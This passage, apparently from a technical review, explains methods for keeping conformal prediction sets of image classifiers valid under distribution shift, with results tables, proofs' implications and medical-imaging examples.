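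Siahkali and colleagues point out that when a camera or scanner changes, class frequencies often stay the same while the images within each class change. A blurred cat may then look like a sharp dog, so the same pixels can have different label probabilities in the source and target data. In that case, even exact weights for the images are not enough.

### Scaling by the classifier's uncertainty

Kasa, Taylor and others do without density estimates in *Adapting Prediction Sets to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*. Their method, ECP, relies on entropy, which measures how widely a classifier spreads its probability. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when every label has the same amount. For 90% coverage, the default version works as follows:

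1. Compute the LAC threshold from labelled source data and express it as the minimum probability t that a label needs to enter the set.
2. Compute the entropy of the classifier's output for each unlabelled target input, and let h be the 90th percentile.
3. If h is greater than 1, divide t by h².

With t = 0.2 and h = 1.5, for instance, a label needs a probability of only 0.089.

On ImageNet-R, ECP raised ResNet-50's coverage from 50% to 72%, but the sets grew from 3.4 labels to 23. A milder version that divides by h instead of h² reached 61% coverage with sets of nine labels. Siahkali and colleagues reproduced both results almost exactly. No theorem guarantees the method's coverage, and one cannot tell from the unlabelled images which power of h is right.

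The formula never changes the threshold for a model with only two classes, such as "healthy" and "sick", because entropy then cannot exceed 0.69 in natural units or 1 in bits, so h never passes 1. The method also does not help when a shift makes a classifier confidently wrong, because the entropy stays low.

WQLCP, by Alijani and Najjaran, measures how unfamiliar the target images are using an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The worse the autoencoder rebuilds the images, the more labels WQLCP includes in its sets. Siahkali and colleagues tested WQLCP in nine settings with a coverage target of 80%, and its coverage was at least 95% in eight of them. On MNIST, it reached that coverage with sets containing more than eight of the ten digits. They had to design the autoencoder themselves, so the original version may do better.

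### Pseudo-labels

Pseudo-calibration computes the threshold from target images by treating the classifier's predictions as the true labels. In its plain form, this makes the scores, and therefore the threshold, too low, because the predicted label is always the one the classifier gives the highest probability.

Siahkali and colleagues use a margin-based score, which subtracts the classifier's output for the candidate label from its highest output among the other labels. The score is negative for the predicted label and positive for all the others. A threshold computed from predicted labels is therefore also negative, so each set contains either the predicted label or nothing, and coverage can never exceed the classifier's accuracy. With a target of 80%, the average set size is 0.8 under any shift, so it cannot be used to detect one.

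Their remedy, source-tuned pseudo-calibration, replaces some of the pseudo-labels with random ones:

1. Choose an entropy cut-off. Images below it keep their predicted label, and the rest receive a label drawn at random from all classes.
2. Compute a threshold from these labels on source images, and check its coverage on source images with known labels. Keep the highest cut-off that still gives 80% coverage.
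3. Apply this cut-off to the unlabelled target images and compute the final threshold from them.

Random labels usually fit badly, so they raise the threshold. A shift that makes the classifier less certain pushes more images over the cut-off, which raises the threshold further.

The researchers trained small classifiers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then distorted the images by adding noise and changing their contrast, brightness and position. The table gives coverage, which has a target of 80%, with the average set size in parentheses. The strength of the distortion is σ. The last column shows results after recalibrating on labelled target images.

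| Images | Original threshold | Plain pseudo-labels | Source-tuned | ECP | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, σ = 1.6 | 37% (0.45) | 51% (0.80) | 76% (2.65) | 80% (3.21) | 80% (3.18) |
| MNIST, σ = 2.0 | 24% (0.41) | 33% (0.80) | 53% (2.27) | 62% (3.11) | 80% (5.52) |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.9 | 52% (0.86) | 49% (0.80) | 91% (3.84) | 61% (1.18) | 80% (2.34) |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.5 | 30% (0.83) | 29% (0.79) | 78% (4.84) | 39% (1.24) | 80% (5.06) |
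| CIFAR-100, σ = 0.3 | 75% (4.52) | 42% (0.80) | 93% (15.23) | 95% (17.30) | 80% (5.76) |
| CIFAR-100, σ = 0.7 | 56% (5.01) | 26% (0.81) | 86% (24.56) | 84% (20.47) | 80% (17.05) |

Plain pseudo-labels did worse than no correction on both CIFAR datasets. The source-tuned version reached 80% coverage in six of the nine settings in the full experiment, but it often overshot. For CIFAR-100 at σ = 0.3, it returned 15 labels per image when six would have been enough. ECP overshot on CIFAR-100 and fell far short on CIFAR-10. A user without target labels could not have told whether coverage was too high or too low.

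The method fails on MNIST at σ = 2.0 even though the threshold covers 80% of the partly random pseudo-labels, as intended. For the other 20% of images, the random label is outside the set but the predicted label is inside it, so every set contains the predicted label. However, the true label is missing from the set for 47% of the images, which leaves 53% coverage. The 80% and 20% can be measured from unlabelled images, but the 47% cannot.

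The theorem for this method gives a weak guarantee. It assumes that the class frequencies stay the same and that the images in each class move by a limited distance. Guaranteed coverage is 80% minus the classifier's loss on the target, plus a positive term for the random labels. The loss counts images that the classifier gets wrong and those it gets right by only a small margin over the other labels. For CIFAR-100 at σ = 0.3, guaranteed coverage is 36%, far below the 93% observed. Computing this figure requires target labels. Without them, the user has to bound the target loss using the source loss and the size of the shift.

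The procedure does not use target labels for tuning. In the main experiment, however, the researchers made the distorted images from the same photographs they used to choose the cut-off. When they repeated the test with separate photographs, coverage changed by up to 7.7 points.

The method did better on natural shifts. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are newly collected test sets with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. With the original threshold, the prediction sets contained the true label for 66% of CIFAR-10.1 images and 64% of CIFAR-10.2 images. Source-tuned pseudo-calibration raised this coverage to 92% and 88% with just over two labels per image, while ECP reached 71% and 68% with about one. Recalibration on labelled images needed 1.4 and 1.5 labels per image to reach 80% coverage.

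With 1,000 classes, the random labels make the sets very large. A label drawn at random from a thousand usually ranks far down the classifier's list, so the threshold rises sharply when many images receive random labels. Siahkali and colleagues tested the method with ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, with a coverage target of 90%. Across three types of corruption and five severity levels, its average coverage was 99%, with 508 labels per image on average. ECP covered 82% with 45 labels, while recalibration on labelled images returned 145.

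### Optimal transport

Optimal transport finds the way to turn one distribution into another that moves probability the least overall, taking into account how far each piece moves. Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025) use it in *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* to improve the scores of CLIP and similar models. Their method, Conf-OT, takes the calibration and test images together and adjusts their class probabilities so that the total for each class matches its frequency in the calibration set, while otherwise staying as close as possible to the model's similarity scores. It then applies ordinary conformal prediction to the adjusted probabilities.

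Conf-OT treats calibration and test images alike in this step, so they remain exchangeable if they were exchangeable before. On 15 datasets, the researchers report sets up to 20% smaller at the same coverage. This is a real gain, because the adjustment can change which labels rank highest. But the labelled calibration images have to come from the same distribution as the test images, because Conf-OT corrects only for the difference between a model's pretraining data and its new task.

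*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) addresses the second problem by estimating how much a shift reduces coverage. It averages the coverage error over all values of α, a measure that Siahkali and colleagues also adopt. This average can be small even when the error is large at the α a user has chosen. If coverage falls by 20 points for every α between 0.05 and 0.15 and is correct everywhere else, the average error is only two points. Unlabelled images also cannot be used to detect a change in how they would be labelled.

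### A limit on how far the scores move

A user can assume a limit on how much the shift changes the true-label scores instead of estimating the shift. If no score rises by more than η, adding η to the threshold preserves coverage. This assumption limits the Wasserstein-∞ distance, which is the largest distance that any piece of probability has to move to turn the source scores' distribution into the new one. It allows for scores that never occurred in the source, unlike the divergence limit of Cauchois and colleagues.

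A single badly affected image can make the required η very large. The Lévy–Prokhorov distance allows for this by letting a share ρ of the scores change by any amount. The user raises the threshold to a higher percentile, such as from the 90th to the 92nd for 90% coverage with ρ = 0.02, and then adds η. Aolaritei and colleagues (2025) proved marginal coverage for this rule, apart from a small correction for the number of calibration examples. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, added a PAC version.

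The experiments used ResNet-152 and LAC scores, with 1,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs for calibration and corrupted versions of the other 49,000 for testing. Under Gaussian noise, coverage of the ordinary 90% sets fell from 87% at severity 1 to 50% at severity 5. The table shows the results over 200 runs for the mildest motion blur, the only condition for which the paper reports set sizes in detail. The PAC methods aim for at least 90% coverage in at least 90% of the runs.

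| Method | η | ρ | Average coverage | Runs with at least 90% coverage | Median set size | Runs that returned all 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sets | – | – | 87.4% | 1.5% | 1.8 | 0% |
| Wasserstein, PAC | 0.008 | – | 94.8% | 100% | 4.4 | 3% |
| Lévy–Prokhorov, marginal | 0.002 | 0.02 | 90.7% | 74.5% | 2.5 | 0% |
| Lévy–Prokhorov, PAC | 0.002 | 0.02 | 96.0% | 100% | 6.8 | 0% |
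| Lévy–Prokhorov, PAC with an added radius | 0.002 | 0.02 | 96.7% | 98% | 10.7 | 34% |

Long and colleagues used the true labels of the corrupted images at severity 1 to choose η and ρ so that this method would reach 90% coverage on those images. The 90.7% in the third row is therefore not evidence that the method works on unseen data, and a user who had such labels could have recalibrated instead. The results at higher severities, where the limits stayed the same, are more informative. The PAC version in the fourth row still met its criterion at severity 2 for noise, blur and fog, but every method lost coverage as the damage increased.

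Much of the growth in set size comes from the PAC version's allowance for an unlucky calibration set, not from the shift. This allowance raises the threshold's rank by 3.4 percentage points, compared with two points for ρ. The PAC version calculates it with a simple but loose formula, which gave sets of 2.7 labels on average on unshifted images, compared with 2.0 for an exact calculation.

The added radius in the last row replaces this formula with a fixed increase of 0.02 in the threshold. LAC scores cannot exceed 1, and on ImageNet the threshold is often close to that limit. If it is 0.985, a label needs a probability of at least 1.5% to enter the set. Adding 0.008 lowers the requirement to 0.7%, and adding 0.022 takes the threshold past 1, so every label enters. This happened in about a third of the runs. The researchers therefore recommend a small η for such scores and a larger ρ, which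 enlarges the sets more slowly. They leave open how to estimate η or ρ from data.

### Labels after each prediction

A user who learns the true label after every prediction does not need to assume a limit on the shift, but the sets take time to adjust. Suppose strong noise suddenly raises the miss rate from 10% to 50%. With a step size of 0.005, the α(t) of Gibbs and Candès initially falls by an average of 0.002 per prediction, so it takes at least 45 predictions to fall from 0.1 to 0.01. A step size of 0.05 would be ten times as fast but would make the sets unstable when there is little shift.

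Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023) avoid choosing a single adaptation speed in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*. Their method, SAOCP, starts a new learner at every step and gives the learners limited lifetimes of different lengths. Each learner adjusts its own threshold after every label, and SAOCP combines the thresholds, giving more weight to learners that have recently performed well. After a sudden shift, learners started after the change can quickly gain weight because they carry no history from before it.

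The researchers prove that over any interval, SAOCP's loss stays close to that of the best fixed threshold for that interval. The loss penalizes thresholds that are too high or too low. The result is stronger than a guarantee about the long-run average, but it doesn't guarantee 90% coverage in each interval. They tested SAOCP on images whose corruption changed in severity suddenly or gradually, and report better coverage and smaller sets than with earlier online methods. The sets can be smaller because a method that adapts quickly can lower its threshold when the images improve.

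### A small labelled sample

With a few hundred labelled examples from the target distribution, a user can recalibrate the old classifier and recover the ordinary coverage guarantee, whatever the shift. With 200 labels, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. But the prediction sets may still miss the true label too often on the inputs that the shift affected most, if these are a small part of the target data.

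Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, use some of the labels to find those inputs. They split the labelled sample into two parts. On the first, they record whether the old classifier was right about each example and train an audit model to predict this. The audit model can use the input itself and signals such as the classifier's highest probability. They use the second part to calibrate the sets, in one of three ways:

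- ACP-MC turns the audit model's output into new class probabilities. If the old classifier predicts "tumour" and the audit model gives it a 30% chance of being right, "tumour" gets a probability of 0.3 and "normal" gets 0.7. With more than two classes, the remaining probability has to be divided among the other labels.
- ACP-AEC keeps the old scores but computes separate thresholds for inputs above and below a predicted reliability of 0.7.
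- ACP-ACC does the same for several overlapping groups, with cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.9.

One test used a classifier trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. In the target data, 90% of the images were ordinary and 10% had the most severe change in contrast. The table shows the results with 500 labelled target images and a desired coverage of 90%, again with set sizes in parentheses. An image counts as unreliable if the old classifier was right about no more than a third of the 50 most similar images in a separate labelled sample, and as reliable if it was right about more than two thirds.

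| Method | All images | Unreliable images | Reliable images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier, recalibrated | 90.0% (1.9) | 44.3% (3.4) | 95.2% (1.5) |
| New classifier trained on the target sample | 90.0% (7.3) | 80.2% (6.9) | 91.3% (7.3) |
| ACP-MC | 89.8% (3.7) | 85.9% (8.2) | 90.0% (2.7) |
| ACP-AEC | 90.2% (2.6) | 67.4% (6.0) | 92.4% (1.8) |
| ACP-ACC | 90.6% (3.1) | 76.8% (7.1) | 91.7% (2.1) |

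For marginal coverage alone, recalibration is the best choice because it reached the target with the smallest sets, even with only 200 labels. Auditing raised coverage of the unreliable images from 44% to between 67% and 86%, but mostly by returning more labels. Choosing 8.2 of the ten labels at random would already cover 82% of the images, so the 86% for ACP-MC is only a small improvement. Users can tell from these sets that the classifier is unreliable on an image, but the sets hardly narrow down the answer.

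The number of extra labels fell as the damaged images became more common. When they made up 40% of the target data, recalibration needed 4.8 labels per image and covered 77% of the unreliable images, while ACP-ACC needed 5.3 and covered 93%.

Auditing worked better on Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of tissue from several hospitals, where the classifier only decides whether there is a tumour. Zhou and colleagues trained the classifier on images from one hospital and drew 40% of the target images from another. Recalibration produced sets averaging 1.28 labels, which covered 90% of all images but only 49% of the unreliable ones. ACP-MC also covered 90% of all images, but it covered 91% of the unreliable ones and reduced the average set to 1.09 labels. With two classes, if the classifier is probably wrong, the other label is probably right, so the audit model can reverse the prediction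 instead of adding a label. Training a new classifier on the target sample covered 89% of the unreliable images, with larger sets overall.

All three versions have a proven guarantee of marginal coverage. ACP-AEC and ACP-ACC also guarantee 90% coverage within the groups that the audit model forms, but these can differ from the truly unreliable inputs. Zhou and colleagues bound the resulting loss by

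(1 + α) × (share of inputs in the wrong group) / (share of inputs in the group of interest).

If 10% of the inputs are truly unreliable and the audit model puts 5% of all inputs in the wrong group, the guaranteed coverage of the unreliable inputs can drop by 1.1 × 0.05/0.10, or 55 percentage points, from 90% to 35%. This explains how ACP-ACC could cover only 77% of the unreliable CIFAR-10 images without violating its theorem.

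### Requirements and results compared

The last column gives coverage before and after the correction, with the average or median set size in parentheses where the researchers report it. Targets and datasets differ, so comparing rows does not show which method is better.

| Method | Needed from the target | Target labels used for tuning | Status of the coverage claim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
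| Estimated importance weights | Unlabelled inputs | No | Proved only for exact weights under covariate shift | Wing noise, target 90%: 82% to 91% |
| ECP | Unlabelled inputs | Not required, but the power of h is a free choice | Observed only | ImageNet-R, target 90%: 50% (3.4) to 72% (23) |
| Source-tuned pseudo-labels | Unlabelled inputs | No | Proved only at a level far below the target | CIFAR-100 at σ = 0.7, target 80%: 56% (5.0) to 86% (25) |
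| Conf-OT | Labelled calibration images and unlabelled test images | Labels are part of the method | Proved if calibration and test images are exchangeable | Sets up to 20% smaller at the same coverage |
| Lévy–Prokhorov limit, marginal | Values for η and ρ | Yes, in the experiment | Proved if the shift stays within the limit | Mild motion blur, target 90%: 87% (1.8) to 91% (2.5) |
| SAOCP | The true label after every prediction | Labels are part of the method | Proved for a loss over each interval, not for coverage in each interval | Better coverage and smaller sets than earlier online methods |
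| Recalibration | A small labelled sample | Labels are part of the method | Proved for marginal coverage | CIFAR-10 with 10% damaged images, target 90%: 90% (1.9) |
| ACP-ACC | A small labelled sample | Labels are part of the method | Proved for marginal coverage and for the audit model's groups | Unreliable images in the same test, compared with recalibration: 44% (3.4) to 77% (7.1) |

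## Coverage of individual classes after a shift

Most of the corrections above aim for marginal coverage, which can reach 90% while the prediction sets keep missing the same few classes. This happens even without a distribution shift. Kasa and Taylor calibrated and tested three networks on the plant photographs of PlantNet-300K. Marginal coverage was 90% with every network and score, but between 43% and 74% of the 1,081 species had coverage below 90%.

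ViT-B had both the highest share, 74% with LAC, and the lowest, 43% with APS, whose sets were eight times as large. Such counts overstate the problem when test images are scarce, and Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, point out that 69% of the species have fewer than ten test images. Average per-species coverage, which does not have this bias, was 46% with LAC and 74% with APS.

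### One threshold per class

The direct remedy is Mondrian, or classwise, calibration, which gives each class its own threshold, computed only from calibration examples of that class. A label enters the prediction set if its score is at or below its own threshold. If calibration and test examples are exchangeable within each class, the rank argument applies to each class separately, so every class is guaranteed at least 90% coverage.

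Setting a separate threshold for each class makes prediction sets larger. At α = 0.1, a class with fewer than nine calibration examples has an infinite threshold, so its label enters every set. When Ding and colleagues applied separate thresholds to PlantNet-300K with LAC scores, no species had coverage below 50%, but the sets averaged 780 labels. With a single threshold, the sets averaged 1.57 labels and 421 species had coverage below 50%.

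Kasa and Taylor report much smaller classwise LAC sets, averaging 11 to 14 labels, with coverage still below 90% for 34% to 44% of species. They cannot have used infinite thresholds for the hundreds of species with too few examples, because each of those labels would then appear in every set. Finite thresholds keep the sets small, but the coverage guarantee no longer holds for those species.

Clustered conformal prediction is a compromise between one common threshold and a separate threshold for each class. It groups classes with similar score distributions and computes one threshold per group, so each threshold uses more data than a single class provides. If a class has too few examples to choose a group for it, the method uses the common threshold.

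Another compromise is to aim for high macro-coverage, the unweighted average of the coverage rates of all classes. Ding and colleagues prove that ranking labels by p(y | x)/p(y), the label's probability for the input divided by its overall frequency, gives the smallest sets for a given macro-coverage. Suppose orchids make up 0.01% of the training images and daisies 2%, and the classifier assigns a photograph a probability of 0.05 for orchid and 0.60 for daisy. The ratios are 500 and 30, so orchid enters the set first.

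On PlantNet-300K, using this ratio as the score with a single threshold reduced the number of species below 50% coverage from 421 to 180, while the average set grew only from 1.57 to 2.57 labels. The method guarantees marginal coverage, not macro-coverage. Even a macro-coverage guarantee would allow a class to have no coverage, since nine classes with 100% coverage and one with 0% average 90%.

Ding and colleagues also mixed each species' own threshold with the common one. Giving the former 99% of the weight cut the average set from 780 labels to 7.6. The sets shrink because the method replaces an infinite threshold with 1, the highest possible LAC score, before mixing. If the common threshold is 0.8, the mixture is 0.998, so a rare species needs a probability of at least 0.2% to enter the set. Most rare species fall below that on most photographs. The guaranteed marginal coverage drops to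 1 − 2α, or 80%, although observed coverage stayed close to 90%.

### Failing classes on ImageNet-Sketch

After a shift, even classes with plenty of calibration data can fall below their target coverage. Sharma and Dutta measured the coverage of individual classes for CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP on ImageNet-Sketch, where marginal APS coverage was about 86%. In each model family, 10% to 12% of classes had coverage below 70%, and 41% to 44% were below the 90% target. For the worst class, none of the prediction sets contained the true label.

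With 1,000 classes and only about 50 sketches in each, some class will do badly by chance. Sharma and Dutta simulated how badly:

1. Assume that every class has a true coverage of 90%, and draw 50 hits or misses for each class at that rate.
2. Record the coverage of the worst class.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times. The floor is the 2.5th percentile of the recorded values.

For 50 images per class, the floor is 70%. A class with a true coverage of 90% falls below it about once in 57,000 tries, so chance cannot explain 100 or more classes below the floor. The simulation assumes 90% coverage for every class, which a single threshold does not guarantee. But even if every class had the observed average of 86%, only about one in 1,000 would fall below the floor.

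Coverage was already uneven on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where the worst class had about 20%. A difficult task can make coverage uneven even without a shift. On Stanford Cars, which has 196 car models, CLIP's marginal coverage was 90% but its worst class had 18%, compared with a minimum of 56%.

The effect of a shift is clearer on Food-101, a collection of photographs of 101 dishes, because the models did well on it before the shift. On clear photographs, fewer than 1% of the classes were below the floor for any of the three models. After Sharma and Dutta blurred the test images, the share rose to 52% for OpenCLIP and 18% for SigLIP. It was 1% for CLIP, whose sets grew from 1.6 labels to 11.8.

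### Why photographs do not reveal which classes will fail

Coverage on the sketches tended to be lower in classes that the models recognized less often. Sharma and Dutta found a Spearman's ρ of 0.68 to 0.72 between a class's coverage on the sketches and its accuracy on them. Spearman's ρ is a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

The prediction set contained the true label 97% to 99% of the time when the model's best guess was right, and 65% to 75% of the time when it was wrong. If mistakes were equally severe in every class, even a class with no correct guesses would have at least 65% coverage. The classes with coverage near zero must contain unusually bad mistakes, in which the model ranks the true label very low or gives a wrong label a very high probability. The true label had a median rank of fifth to ninth in the failing classes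 and first in the others.

A class's coverage, accuracy, average confidence and true-label probability on the original photographs each barely predicted its coverage on sketches (ρ of 0.06 to 0.19). Part of the contrast with target accuracy comes from the measurements. Target accuracy and target coverage are computed from the same sketches, which raises their correlation, while the source measures use at most 50 photographs per class, so noise weakens their correlations. Sharma and Dutta tested each measure separately, so a model that combined several might predict coverage better.

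The thresholds changed as unpredictably as the coverage. The threshold computed for each class from photographs correlated only weakly with the one it needed on sketches (ρ of 0.09 to 0.20), and about 55% of the classes needed a higher threshold on sketches.

### Attempted repairs

Sharma and Dutta then tried several ways to restore coverage of the failing classes. The table gives the results for CLIP with APS on ImageNet-Sketch.

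| Method | Target data used | Marginal coverage | Worst-class coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | None | 86% | 0% | 26.7 |
| One threshold, calibrated for 99.9% coverage | None | 99.8% | 31% | 453 |
| Class thresholds from photographs | None | 87% | 0% | 45.3 |
| Clustered classes | None | 83% | 0% | 29.6 |
| Conf-OT | Unlabelled sketches | 90% | 0% | 27.9 |
| Class thresholds from sketches | Labelled sketches | 91% | 75% | 39.2 |

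Class thresholds raised worst-class coverage on photographs from about 20% to between 52% and 55%. On sketches, they made the prediction sets 70% larger without improving worst-class coverage.

Conf-OT, which rebalances the class probabilities using the unlabelled test images, came closest to restoring coverage without labels. It cut the average shortfall per class from 6.8 percentage points to 3.7. But coverage of the worst class stayed at or below 2% at every setting Sharma and Dutta tried, and it was zero with the original developers' code. The shift from photographs to sketches breaks the exchangeability that Conf-OT needs for its guarantee.

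Computing class thresholds from the models' own predictions on the sketches lowered marginal coverage to between 61% and 71%, and 36% to 57% of the classes were below the floor. These predictions, used as pseudo-labels, are wrong most often in the classes whose thresholds need the most correction. Withholding every set with more than five labels gave coverage of 88% to 90% on the remaining images, but for CLIP only 47% of the sketches remained.

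Only labelled sketches brought a large improvement. Sharma and Dutta describe the resulting 75% coverage for the worst class as still below target, but it is above their own floor of 70%, so it is compatible with a true coverage of 90% in every class.

This repair requires many labelled examples. With five or fewer per class, every threshold was infinite and the prediction sets contained all 1,000 classes. The worst class had coverage of 41% to 46% with ten examples per class, and 50% to 55% with 15 per class, or 15,000 in total. Unlucky calibration samples explain much of the shortfall. With ten examples, the threshold is the highest of their ten scores. True coverage is below 50% if all ten scores fall in the lower half of the class's score distribution, which has a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. We should therefore expect this to happen in about one of the 1,000 classes.

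### Two hospitals with identical scans

These repairs fail, and *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* proves that no method can find the right class thresholds for every possible shift without target labels. The proof uses two target distributions that produce the same unlabelled inputs but need different thresholds.

Suppose a clinic's model is used at two hospitals that send the same mix of scans. Faint spots on the lungs are old scars at one hospital and early signs of an outbreak at the other.

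| Type of scan | Share of scans | LAC score of "sick" | Scar hospital | Outbreak hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense shadow | 10% | 0.1 to 0.4 | Sick | Sick |
| Faint spots | 40% | 0.9 | Healthy | Sick |
| Clear lungs | 50% | 0.99 | Healthy | Healthy |

At the scar hospital, a threshold of 0.4 for "sick" covers every sick patient. At the outbreak hospital, 50 of every 100 patients are sick, and the same threshold covers only the 10 with dense shadows, so coverage of the sick is 20%. Reaching 90% there requires a threshold of 0.9.

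A method without target labels receives the same information from both hospitals, so it must treat their scans alike. To cover 45 of the 50 sick patients at the outbreak hospital, it has to include "sick" in the prediction sets of at least 35 of the 40 patients with faint spots. At the scar hospital, all of these "sick" labels are wrong. The argument also applies to methods that make random choices, and more unlabelled scans would not help.

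The proof does not say that a method without labels must fail on a particular shift. It says that a method that covers every class under all possible shifts must return unnecessarily large sets under some of them. An assumption about the shift can remove the ambiguity:

- Under covariate shift, faint spots mean the same thing as in the source data. If the source contains enough labelled scans with faint spots, they settle the question.
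- Under label shift, sick patients have faint spots as often as they do in the source, so class thresholds from the source remain valid. In a simulation with 10 and 60 classes, such thresholds kept coverage of the worst class at about 89%.
- A limit on the size of the shift may exclude one of the hospitals. If it allows both, a user can still protect against the worse case by accepting larger sets.

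### The price of a labelled audit

Without such an assumption, the user has to label some target data. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* proposes an audit with a PAC guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all K classes have coverage of at least 1 − α.

1. Label m target examples of each class, and sort their true-label scores.
2. Allow each class a failure probability of δ/(2K).
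3. For each class, choose the lowest of the m scores that gives coverage below 1 − α with no more than this probability.
4. If even the highest score is too risky, set the threshold to infinity.

The highest of m scores gives less than 90% coverage only if all m scores fall in the lowest 90% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.9ᵐ. A finite threshold therefore requires

0.9ᵐ ≤ δ/(2K).

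With δ = 0.05 and six classes, the right-hand side is 0.42%, and m must be at least 53. The table gives the minimum m for other numbers of classes.

| Classes | Labels per class | Total labels |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53 | 318 |
| 60 | 74 | 4,440 |
| 345 | 91 | 31,395 |
| 1,000 | 101 | 101,000 |

The number of labels needed per class grows slowly, with the logarithm of K. But these are the smallest samples that can exclude any label, and they don't produce small sets. With 53 labels from a class, the threshold is the highest score, which covers 98% of that class on average. To bring coverage in every class closer to 90%, the user needs more labels, and halving the permitted excess over 90% takes about four times as many. The researchers prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor if the user fixes the number of labels per class in advance.

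The totals also assume that the user can choose how many examples of each class to label. But a hospital learns the class only after labelling, so if a disease affects 1% of patients, it has to label 5,300 patients to expect 53 cases. In a simulation with 345 classes, where the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, drawing 31,395 examples at random left 59% of the classes with infinite thresholds.

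### Human actions, clip art and sketches

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* compares one source threshold with separate source thresholds for each class under six shifts. Three of the shifts involve recognizing human actions from skeleton movements. Their source is NTU RGB+D 60, a dataset of 60 actions, and the target has new people, a new camera angle, or a different sensor in another dataset, N-UCLA. The other three use CLIP models on images. All thresholds are set for 90% coverage with LAC scores. In each cell, the first figure is for the single threshold and the second is for the class thresholds.

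| Shift | Classes | Marginal coverage | Average of the weakest tenth of classes | Worst class | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New people | 60 | 88%, 88% | 74%, 81% | 70%, 77% | 3.9, 4.7 |
| New camera angle | 60 | 92%, 93% | 83%, 90% | 80%, 88% | 4.2, 5.2 |
| New sensor and dataset | 5 | 50%, 49% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0.7, 0.8 |
| Noise on CIFAR-100 | 100 | 84%, 82% | 56%, 71% | 39%, 67% | 2.6, 3.6 |
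| Office-Home, clip art to photographs | 65 | 98%, 97% | 82%, 89% | 19%, 86% | 1.6, 3.3 |
| DomainNet, sketches to photographs | 345 | 97%, 95% | 87%, 78% | 46%, 62% | 4.9, 13.9 |

On Office-Home, marginal coverage was well above target, which alone would suggest that the sets were too cautious, yet one class had coverage of only 19%. Class thresholds raised that class's coverage to 86%, so source calibration can transfer much better than it did on ImageNet-Sketch. On DomainNet, class thresholds improved coverage for the worst class but lowered average coverage across the weakest tenth of classes and almost tripled the set size. With the new sensor, they changed almost nothing. The source thresholds alone did not indicate which of these results to expect.

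The researchers also used one source split to measure how many target labels the action classifier needed for new people. Source class thresholds gave the weakest tenth of the classes an average coverage of 79%. Ordinary class thresholds from 19 target labels per class gave only 76%, because the samples were small. They gave higher coverage than the source thresholds only at about 42 labels per class, or 2,500 in total.

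The PAC audit needed 74 labels per class to give finite thresholds for all 60 classes, as the formula predicts. Its prediction sets were larger than those from ordinary target thresholds with the same labels because its guarantee holds for every class at once with high confidence. They were 4.4 times as large with 79 labels per class and 2.3 times as large with 149.

### Is the classifier or the threshold at fault?

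These failures may be due to poor accuracy rather than poor calibration. If a model does not recognize a sketch of a particular object, changing the threshold will not enable it to. The strong correlation between coverage and accuracy supports this explanation. Sharma and Dutta accept that poor recognition accounts for a large part of the problem, but they could not fully separate its effect from that of calibration.

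But all the repairs in their table used the same classifier. Resetting only the thresholds with labelled sketches raised coverage of the worst class from 0% to 75%, and the average prediction set grew from 27 labels to 39. The choice of conformal score also matters. With CLIP, 12% of classes were below the coverage floor with APS and 20% with RAPS.

Greater accuracy did not solve the problem either. Larger models recognized more of the sketches, but the share of classes below the floor stayed between 10% and 13%. Among six models of equal size trained on different data, DFN had the largest such share, at 14.5%, although it was second only to SigLIP in accuracy on photographs. More accurate models have stricter thresholds, which leave no extra margin for the classes that remain difficult.

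The classifier determines how many labels a prediction set needs to cover a difficult class, and the threshold controls whether the set can include that many. Training a better model can reduce the set size needed for coverage, but the user still needs target labels or a justified assumption about the shift to set the thresholds.

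## Medical classifiers at new sites and with new disease rates

When a hospital adopts a classifier from elsewhere, the scanner, the patients, the recorded measurements and the disease rate can all change at once. Most clinical studies measure how much coverage falls at the new site without separating these causes. Many also use only two labels, such as "sick" and "healthy", so a prediction set that contains both rules out neither.

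### Images from another hospital

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, trained five ResNet-34 networks to recognize tumour tissue in Camelyon17 images from three hospitals. The networks classified an average of 97.6% of the images correctly. With APS thresholds computed from 1,000 labelled images, the prediction sets met their coverage targets on other images from the same three hospitals but fell short on images from two new ones. The experiments may be older than the August 2025 preprint, because their training setup follows a benchmark that Mehrtens and others published in 2023.

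In a separate test, the researchers simulated label shift, as in Si and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, by resampling the original hospitals' images to change only the class frequencies. Coverage again missed the target, so it can fail at a hospital with identical scanners because the disease rate is different. The paper plots the results as curves and does not give the size of either loss.

Set size sometimes reveals a new site. *Three Applications of Conformal Prediction for Rating Breast Density in Mammography* (2022) compared mammograms from the DMIST screening trial with those from Massachusetts General Hospital. For this comparison, the researchers examined one of their networks, EfficientNet-B5, which sorted mammograms into four density categories, at a target coverage of 95%. At the new hospital, coverage fell below the target much more often and the prediction sets were larger.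 Many more sets contained all four categories, especially for breasts in the two densest categories. A hospital could have noticed this change without any labeled mammograms, although the larger sets did not prevent the loss of coverage.

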